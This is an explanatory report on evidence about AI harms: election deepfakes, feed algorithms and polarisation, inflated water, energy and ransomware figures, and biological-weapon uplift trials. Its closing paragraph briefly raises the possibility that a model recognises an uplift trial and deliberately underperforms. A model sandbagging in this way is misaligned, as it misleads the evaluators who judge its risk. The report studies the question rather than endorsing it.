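American campaigns have since become much more willing to use AI in their advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 33 advertisements made or altered with AI by May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) raised the count to 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on showing them. By mid-October the count had reached 220 and spending had reached $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on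 AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put final spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle.

The increase is real, but "3,000 times" depends on a tiny starting figure. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) put the 2024 total at $50,000. The $187 million is also less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion that the advertising tracker AdImpact had forecast for all political advertising in the 2026 cycle. Most of the money paid for airtime, which a campaign has to buy whether or not it uses AI.

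Not all of these advertisements were deepfakes. The Wesleyan researchers included any with AI-made visuals, so an artificial background counts the same as an invented speech. But they relied on news reports, disclaimers and their own staff's suspicions to find advertisements, and they are sure they missed some. In their September count, 69% of the advertisements carried no disclaimer about AI, and Republican candidates or groups supporting them had paid for 80%.

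One of the best-known examples mixed real and fabricated material. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a video in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appeared to read his old social media posts. He had written the posts but never filmed the video, and the fake Talarico also added approving remarks such as "So true" (The Express Tribune, 2026). The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner.

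Foreign governments also took part. Two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees said Russia was behind a series of deepfake celebrities who urged Americans not to vote for Democrats (Meduza, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for*, 2026). *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught Iranian operatives using ChatGPT to write almost 100 news stories under the names of seven invented reporters, and that legitimate outlets published some of them. It also reports that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. People who spoke to DiMolfetta for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026)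 said cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had weakened.

Deepfakes did become a normal part of campaigns, but later than the warnings predicted. Campaign spending on them doesn't show whether they changed votes, because campaigns spend heavily on many things that barely work. Good estimates of their effect may take a while. The large experiment on Acronym's 2020 advertisements came out more than two years after that election.

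KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media and seemed at least as credible. Real political advertisements usually have small effects, so a deepfake that did as well would have the same small effect at a lower cost. The greater danger is a fake released two days before a close vote that shows something no honest advertisement could, such as a candidate confessing to a crime. The average effect of typical deepfakes is little help in predicting the effect of such a fake.

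Fakes can also do harm without changing anyone's vote. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Walker, in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026), that the main harm may be that people dismiss real footage as fake. In 2024, people dismissed genuine photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally this way. The Atlantic Council (2024) called this an ironic result after months of warnings about AI deception.

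### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes have nonetheless done harm outside elections. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, schoolboys used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than 20 girls, and in 2024 a court gave 15 of the boys a year's probation.

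It is far easier to defraud or humiliate someone with a deepfake than to swing an election with one. A fraudster has to deceive one person who can move money. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. To swing an election, a deepfake has to change the behaviour of thousands of people who already have opinions about the candidates, while opponents and journalists try to expose it.

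### Do feeds make people extreme?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave the best-known version of the claim about algorithms in 2018, when she wrote in *The New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She argued that its software, built to keep people watching, kept offering them more extreme versions of whatever they had started with. Critics made a similar charge against Facebook, with some support from inside the company. In 2020, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal presentation from 2016, according to which Facebook's own recommendations led to 64% of all decisions to join extremist groups.

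That figure is disturbing, but it is a share of an unknown total, and it does not show what people believed before they joined. To confirm the claim, researchers would have to show that algorithms steer people towards extreme material they were not looking for, that people watch it, and that it changes them.

In 2020, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that recorded which videos YouTube recommended and which ones they watched (*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, 2023). About 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for roughly 80% of the time spent on such channels. These viewers tended to have scored high on racial and gender resentment in earlier surveys. Most reached the videos through subscriptions or links from other sites, and YouTube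 rarely recommended extremist channels to people who did not already subscribe to one.

A record of real viewing can't separate what the algorithm does from what the viewer wants. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) managed to separate them in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Their method had three steps:

1. They gave several automated accounts the same viewing history, copied from a real person.
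2. One account went on watching whatever that person had actually watched next.
3. The others ignored the person's choices and followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.

The accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people did, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. On average, then, the algorithm moderated people's viewing, which their own choices made more partisan. When an account switched from partisan to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, but those on the home page took longer.

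Both studies came after YouTube changed its system. In 2019 the company said it had cut by 70% the time Americans spent on "borderline" videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Tufekci may therefore have been right about YouTube in 2018, and if so, her warning may have helped bring about the change that made it outdated. The studies can't settle that, but they show that the claim was false for most users by the early 2020s.

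### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Testing the third step, a change in the person, requires an experiment on people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design several around the 2020 American election. Each experiment randomly assigned users who had agreed to take part.

| Study | Change | People | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues (2023) | Newest posts first instead of the algorithm's choice | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | Three months |
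| Nyhan and colleagues (2023) | About a third less content from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months |
| Allcott and colleagues (2024) | No access to the platform | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Six weeks |

The changes altered what people saw. Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But none of the three changes had a significant effect on polarisation, whether the researchers measured it as disagreement over policy or as dislike of the other party. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

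Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta took emergency measures around the election which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing against an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. This is a good reason not to apply their result to Facebook at other times, but it does not make the comparison itself wrong.

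The short duration of the experiments is a bigger problem, because many participants had already spent a decade or more on Facebook before the three months studied. The experiments also changed individual participants' feeds while leaving the feeds of people around them the same. If algorithms reward politicians and publishers for being angry, the whole country's politics may become angrier, and no experiment of this kind would detect it.

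Averages can also hide large effects on small groups. Suppose a feed radicalised one user in 1,000. An experiment with 23,000 people would include about 23 such users, split between the two groups, and the average would hardly move. On a platform with 200 million users, the same rate would mean 200,000 radicalised people. The experiments show that these feeds did not noticeably polarise the typical user over a few months. That refutes the popular claim that everyone is in a "filter bubble", but it doesn't rule out a rarer and more serious harm.

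### Two experiments on X

Summerfield and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had begun to doubt that filter bubbles increase partisanship. They suggested that it increases because algorithms often favour the most divisive posts.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested that idea without X's cooperation in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For ten days, the extension moved those posts up or down in their feeds. People who saw fewer of them felt warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compared this to about three years of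 change in such feelings nationwide.

The extension's result contradicts the Meta results less than it may seem to. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of around 20 points, a shift of 2 points is about 0.1 standard deviations, which is just small enough that Nyhan and colleagues could have missed it. The extension also targeted hostile posts specifically, while the Meta experiments changed the feed more broadly. Ten days is too short to know whether the effect lasts or grows.

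In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from 2023 that randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to either X's own algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions. For example, they became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalty and their dislike of the other side did not change. The algorithm therefore shifted opinion in one direction rather than causing the polarisation that critics of algorithms had usually described. This effect may be particular to X in the year after Elon Musk bought it.

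Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was gone. The same thing could have affected the Facebook result, because Guess and colleagues also tested what happens when people who have used an algorithm for years stop using it. If its influence persists in the accounts they follow and the opinions they have formed, the experiment would find no effect even if the algorithm had changed them long before. A better test, which only the platforms could easily run, would randomly assign new users to one feed or the other when they join and track them for years.

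## How did figures for AI's water use, energy use and cyberattacks become inflated?

Some of the best-known figures on AI's water use, energy use and role in cyberattacks were far too high. Most began as real calculations by researchers who had to guess some of the inputs, such as how much power a company's chips drew. People who repeated the results didn't mention the guesses. But AI's total use of electricity and water is growing fast.

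### Five cars

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from developing language models and compared them with familiar activities:

| Activity | Emissions, in pounds of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Training one large Transformer, a standard type of language model | 192 |
| One passenger flying between New York and San Francisco | 1,984 |
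| An average car over its lifetime, including fuel | 126,000 |
| Searching automatically for a better Transformer design | 626,155 |

The last figure almost exactly equals the emissions of five cars. It describes a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many designs to find a good one. Developers rarely run such a search and can reuse the winning design for years. But *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the popular press attributed the search's emissions to training a single model. By the table's numbers, that mistake overstated the emissions from training one model by a factor of more than 3,000.

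The estimate for the search was also wrong. Strubell and colleagues assumed that Google, which ran the search, trained every candidate at full size, but Google's researchers had tested the candidates on a small stand-in task. This misunderstanding made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. For Google, which had more efficient chips and data centres, the estimate was 88 times too high. Instead of 284 tonnes, the search emitted about 3.2, roughly 6% of one car's lifetime emissions. Most of Patterson's team worked at Google, which had an interest in a low number but also had the records that outsiders lacked.

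Strubell and colleagues had a sounder example in the same table, based on the logs of a model they had developed. Training it once emitted 39 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, but six months of experiments took 4,789 runs and emitted 78,468 pounds. Their general point that development emits far more than one training run did not depend on the five-car comparison.

The claim that "training one AI model emits as much as five cars" was a huge exaggeration in 2019, but larger models soon exceeded that figure. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 in 2020 emitted 552 tonnes, nearly as much as ten cars.

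### The energy behind one question

From 2023, many articles reported that one ChatGPT query used 3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. The figure came from the researcher Alex de Vries, who derived it from an analyst firm's estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI rechecked the calculation and found that it was based on answers of about 1,500 words and older chips running at full power. With newer chips and answers of about 400 words, Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh per query.

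The comparison with a Google search relied on an even older number, Google's own 2009 estimate of 0.3 Wh per search, as ZME Science noted. Smithsonian Magazine still repeated the claim that a ChatGPT search uses ten times more electricity than a Google search.

Google then published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which measured the power the company's machines drew while running its Gemini assistant, including idle machines kept in reserve. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh and 0.26 millilitres of cooling water, about five drops. The paper also reported that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. If so, the median prompt had used about 8 Wh a year earlier, more than de Vries's figure. His estimate may have been reasonable for some chatbots when he made it, and become misleading because people kept citing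 it.

Google's figure also has large gaps. It excludes training, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres, and it covers only text prompts. Because it is a median, it is a poor guide to total energy use. Epoch AI estimated that a question with about 200 pages of text attached could use almost 40 Wh. If one prompt in a hundred used 40 Wh and the rest used 0.24 Wh, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 0.64 Wh.

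The newest estimate, from Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, includes some of what Google left out. It is about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy spent developing the model. An American household would need to send more than 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. Ostrovsky added that AI agents use substantially more energy than chatbots because they read more, reason for longer and write more.

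### A bottle of water per email

The bottle-of-water figure first appeared in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on when and where it ran. Its US average was 16.9 millilitres per response. Only 2.2 millilitres of that evaporated at the data centre, and the rest evaporated in generating the electricity.

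In September 2024 *The Washington Post* published a much higher figure, half a litre for a single 100-word email. For *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, Verma and Tan worked with Shaolei Ren, one of the researchers behind the 2023 estimate, who calculated the figure for the newer GPT-4. The exact result was 519 millilitres, assuming that one email takes 140 Wh of electricity, 35 times what Ren's team had assumed for a response from GPT-3. Multiplying 140 Wh by average US water use of about 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, for cooling and electricity generation together, gives 517 millilitres, so the result depended almost entirely on the 140 Wh assumption.

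Ren did not publish how he had arrived at it. Masley, in *I might have found the specific way the "AI uses a bottle..."*, offers a plausible reconstruction from an interview that Ren gave:

1. Ren started with an open model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which by his team's figures used about 5 Wh to write an email.
2. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, 26 times as many, so he multiplied the energy by 26. That gives roughly 133 Wh.
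3. But GPT-4 reportedly used only about 280 billion of its parameters for each word or part of a word, so the energy should have been about 4 times as high, not 26.
4. The 5 Wh came from a laboratory set-up that was probably 4 to 20 times less efficient than a commercial service.

With these and two smaller corrections, Masley gets 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. He campaigns against exaggerated claims about AI and the environment, and several of his corrections are themselves estimates. But a check on prices also suggests that 140 Wh was far too high. *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025), a blog post by an OpenAI employee, compares the cost of the electricity with what OpenAI charged for text. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, 140 Wh costs 1.7 cents, while OpenAI charged at most about 0.12 cents for an email written by GPT-4o. The check is rough because GPT-4o was newer and cheaper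 than the model in the *Post*'s estimate, but it is hard to believe that OpenAI spent about fourteen times its price on electricity alone. Ren has since agreed that the 2024 figure is out of date, and puts an average chatbot response at about 15 millilitres of water, including the water used to generate the electricity.

Verma and Tan had warned that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify", and explained that their figure was for an average American data centre. Others later repeated the claim less carefully. According to Electronic Design's *Thirsty Silicon*, a 100-word prompt "typically" takes a bottle of water "to cool the servers processing it", although by the 2023 estimate only about 13% of the water cools servers. The campaign group Food & Water Watch chose the worst case in *A No Brainer*, which put GPT-4's use at "as much as three" bottles for an email.

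That maximum came from Washington State, where Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT energy emergency* put the figure at 1,408 millilitres, compared with 235 in Texas. Washington gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, and the estimate includes water that evaporates from the reservoirs behind them. Most of that water would evaporate whether or not anyone used ChatGPT. According to Masley, excluding reservoir evaporation would reduce the 2023 estimate for Washington from 47.5 millilitres per response to about 5.5.

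Fortune worked out that one email a week would use 27 litres a year. Someone who sends a chatbot ten short messages a day, or 3,650 a year, would use very different amounts depending on the estimate:

| Estimate | Water per response | Water per year |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, cooling only | 0.26 mL | 1 litre |
| The same, plus water for average US electricity | about 1 mL | 4 litres |
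| Li and colleagues, for GPT-3 | 16.9 mL | 62 litres |
| *The Washington Post*, for GPT-4 | 519 mL | 1,900 litres |

Google left out the water used to generate electricity, so the second row adds it at the rate Li and colleagues used. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, points to the same omission. Ren was among the experts who disputed Google's figure in PC Gamer's *'They're just hiding the critical information'*. Including electricity roughly quadruples the estimate, to about a fifth of a teaspoon. Adding the water used to make chips could raise it further, but there is little public data on that. The French company Mistral assessed its model's whole life cycle and reported 45 millilitres for a typical response, about 170 times Google's figure.

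For scale, people in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, each used about 58,000 litres of water at home in 2019. At that rate, one person used four litres in about 40 minutes and 1,900 litres in 12 days.

### A thousandfold error in Chile

*Empire of AI*, a bestselling book by the journalist Karen Hao, also contained an error about Cerrillos. Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed there could need more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population, according to WIRED (2025). Masley thought this implausible and asked about it. Hao and a Chilean colleague then found that a government document had labelled the residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

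Hao (2025) published a correction with the arithmetic. Google's environmental report allowed for 169 litres of water a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, and the residents had used 5.10 billion. The data centre could therefore use 1.045 times as much water as the residents. Hao took responsibility for not checking whether the original number made sense.

The two still disagree about the ratio. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts it at 0.22, because 169 litres a second is the most Google could draw and data centres rarely run at their maximum. Hao replied that nobody knows how much to reduce the figure for a data centre that hasn't been built, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. "Could use" fairly describes a permitted maximum, but Hao compares that maximum with the residents' actual use, so her comparison probably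 still overstates the difference the data centre would make in a normal year.

Hao also corrected the book's use of the word "consume." The book had said that AI could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027, about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws. Li and colleagues had projected that amount for withdrawal, which includes water that power plants take from a river and then return. They projected that consumption, the part that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return, would be about one-eleventh as much.

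### What figures per message leave out

At 1 millilitre each, a billion short messages a day would need about a million litres of water, spread over many data centres and power plants. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that one large new data centre with evaporative cooling can often need more than a million gallons, or 3.8 million litres, on a hot day. Some planned ones may need eight times that. The water used for short text messages is a poor guide to the industry's total use, because data centres also train models, run agents and do much work unrelated to AI.

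Ren, a co-author of both this study and the original bottle estimate, now emphasises peak demand more than annual totals. Han and colleagues expect that, without further efficiency gains, American data centres will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, about 0.6% to 1.1% of what public water systems supply. But data centres often draw six times as much water on their peak day as on an average day, and a water system has to be able to supply that much during a heatwave. When a company asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, the local water authority's representative answered, "we just don't have the water".

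Han and colleagues estimate that data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030, or 227 to 604 million if they become much more efficient. They compare the higher range with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day. This could easily lead to another inflated headline, because it compares demand on the hottest days with an average. Their annual projection averages roughly 220 to 410 million gallons a day.

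Some local figures for water use don't rely on modelling. Ren (2026) told Vermont legislators in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* that one company's data centres were the largest water user in a city of about 70,000 people in 2025. The *Post*'s article about the bottle also reported that Google's data centres were using nearly a quarter of all the water available in The Dalles, a town in Oregon. Google disclosed that figure only after a long court battle with a newspaper.

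AI uses a few percent of America's electricity, less than air conditioning does, but Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year. If that continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, close to the average used by all of American industry in 2025. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near a data centre after the AI company xAI installed gas turbines to power it.

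### "80% of ransomware attacks"

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the cybersecurity company Safe Security published a working paper titled *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025). They counted 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "threat actors utilizing AI".

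The paper counted every attack by groups it said used AI, whether or not the attack itself did. It lists eight criminal groups, led by LockBit with 815 attacks, and their totals add up to exactly 2,272. The 80.83% is therefore the share of attacks carried out by those eight groups. If one member of LockBit had used a chatbot to polish an email, this method would have counted all 815 as AI attacks. The evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title says the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which was after the period studied. Elsewhere, the paper gives WannaCry, a program that spread in 2017, as an example of an AI-powered attack.

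The claim grew stronger within the paper, where the executive summary says that "AI drives 80%" of attacks. The researchers' own group, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, announced in its *Newsletter #59* (2025) that 80% of attacks "are now powered by AI". Sivesind (2025) repeated this for the trade press in September, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, and assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

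The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that companies that respond to attacks find the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing," he wrote, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the paper's methods. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, as Techzine reported.

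Beaumont's evidence is about how attackers get in, so it doesn't rule out that they used AI to write a message or some code. Nobody has a good estimate of how often they did. AI models have since become much better at hacking, but that doesn't support a figure about 2023 and 2024.

Universities often exaggerate research before journalists see it. For a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research from British universities with the journal articles and the resulting news stories. A third of the releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the article did. When a release did this, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, so some journalists might have exaggerated those findings even if the releases had not. Sumner and colleagues also treated the original article as the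 standard of accuracy, so their method would have missed the main error in the ransomware figure, because the MIT researchers had put "AI-Driven" in their own paper's title.

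## What became of early warnings about what AI models could do?

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would soon outdo radiologists did not come true on schedule, and nobody properly tested the fears about GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. Warnings that AI would help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems looked exaggerated for a time, but have since gained support. Some of the evidence against them was sound when researchers collected it, but went out of date as the models improved.

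### Radiologists

Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI, said at a conference in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as adding that "it might be ten years". Later accounts, such as The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), tend to mention only the five-year estimate.

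Ten years have now passed too, and hospitals still want radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years, or a little under 1% a year.

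These figures are better evidence against Hinton's advice than against his prediction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, treats the two separately. A hospital might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans more accurately, because radiologists have other duties and the number of scans can grow. An AI tool saves one Mayo radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. If such tools cut the average time per patient by a fifth, a hospital with a quarter more patients would still need as many radiologists as before.

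In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", as quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. That is a different direction from his 2016 prediction, in which he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff.

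The claim that hospitals could stop training radiologists has proved false. The narrower claim about reading images may only have been premature, but settling that would take tests of software and radiologists on the same scans, not staff numbers. Hinton overstated his case even on the evidence available in 2016, which was that deep learning had become good at diagnosing images, one part of the job. Gans recalls that neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage objected. Following the advice would have been harmful because radiologists take years to train, so hospitals could not have replaced the missing ones quickly.

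### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company wrote that it was "not releasing the trained model" because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It published a much smaller version instead, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

In later retellings, OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". AbuAssar, in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, puts those words in quotation marks, next to sentences from OpenAI that only express concern and describe an experiment. The retelling has some basis, since a company that withholds a model over possible misuse must think that releasing it carries a risk. But it presents OpenAI's concern as a firm conclusion, which makes GPT-2 more useful to people who cite it as proof that safety advocates raise false alarms.

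OpenAI had some reason for concern. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) describes how its writer, a former OpenAI intern, searched the output of an earlier system in late 2016 for a single sentence that made sense in its conversation. GPT-2 could write a whole news story about English-speaking unicorns. However, the digital rights group EFF fairly complained that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. The company gave no estimate of how much misuse to expect, so its statement contained little that could be overstated or checked.

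OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 over the following months and the full model by the end of the year. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that the delays gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. Nobody knows whether the delays prevented any harm, because nobody could measure how much disinformation an immediate release would have produced. The warning about GPT-2 was therefore never tested. Iranian operatives did write news stories with ChatGPT in 2026, but they were using a much better model.

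### Help with biological weapons

Some people fear that chatbots could give untrained people enough expert help to make a biological weapon. Researchers measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), an early classroom exercise found that chatbots would supply relevant information, but it produced no controlled estimate of uplift. Without one, the exercise could not show whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have.

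The research organisation RAND ran one of the first controlled tests. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 small teams draw up attack plans, and randomly chose which teams could use a language model as well as the internet. DailyAI reported that the plans made with AI were marginally less viable and that none of the plans would have worked. The difference in viability was well within what chance could produce.

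RAND concluded that "the existing generation" of models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The wording was careful because 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Mouton also warned that later models might be able to help attackers.

OpenAI tested people working alone to find key pieces of information and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to a correction that had changed what counted as statistically significant. But Walsh thought even "mild uplift" might be an overstatement, because finding information is not the same as making a weapon.

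Company trials in 2025 were more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials with novices found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. (LLM stands for large language model.) The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic's decision does not prove that the danger was real, because a company can sensibly take precautions on evidence too weak to establish a harm.

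Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 57 people with little biology experience worked on problems at a computer, some for up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy was still only about 17%, compared with about 5% without AI, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study.

Experts had also taken four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. But the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written and multiple-choice results also depend on only ten novices, who alternated between working with AI and without it. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with AI, so people with more practice using AI might have gained more.

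### A laboratory trial of last year's models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work, which found no such advantage. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safety filters off. They spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks chosen to represent the skills at issue. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

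So few people succeeded that the main result is inconclusive. The interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

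Other results favoured AI slightly. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. In a pooled analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

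The result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, what share of novices would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
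| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half did not change their estimate and nine raised it. A small change seems right because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be only 7% if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

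That may be too low. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. One core task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people with AI got this step right but only 12 went on to complete the task, which suggested that a lack of practical skill had stopped the rest. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could succeed, and the 12 who completed the task were 41% of that group.

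Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They did not test the newer models with a new group of novices, so we still don't know how much more those models would help.

The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out six months later, when some of its models already had successors. It is still useful evidence about the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Anyone who cites it in late 2026 as proof that AI can't help novices in a laboratory is claiming something the trial didn't test. Alarming claims also become outdated, as the figure of 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT question did.

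A null result may also occur because a model recognises that it is in an uplift trial and underperforms, a possibility raised in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The paper reports that the best models score about 52% on a test of virology knowledge where experts score about 22%, but it describes the evidence on uplift as ambiguous and uneven.

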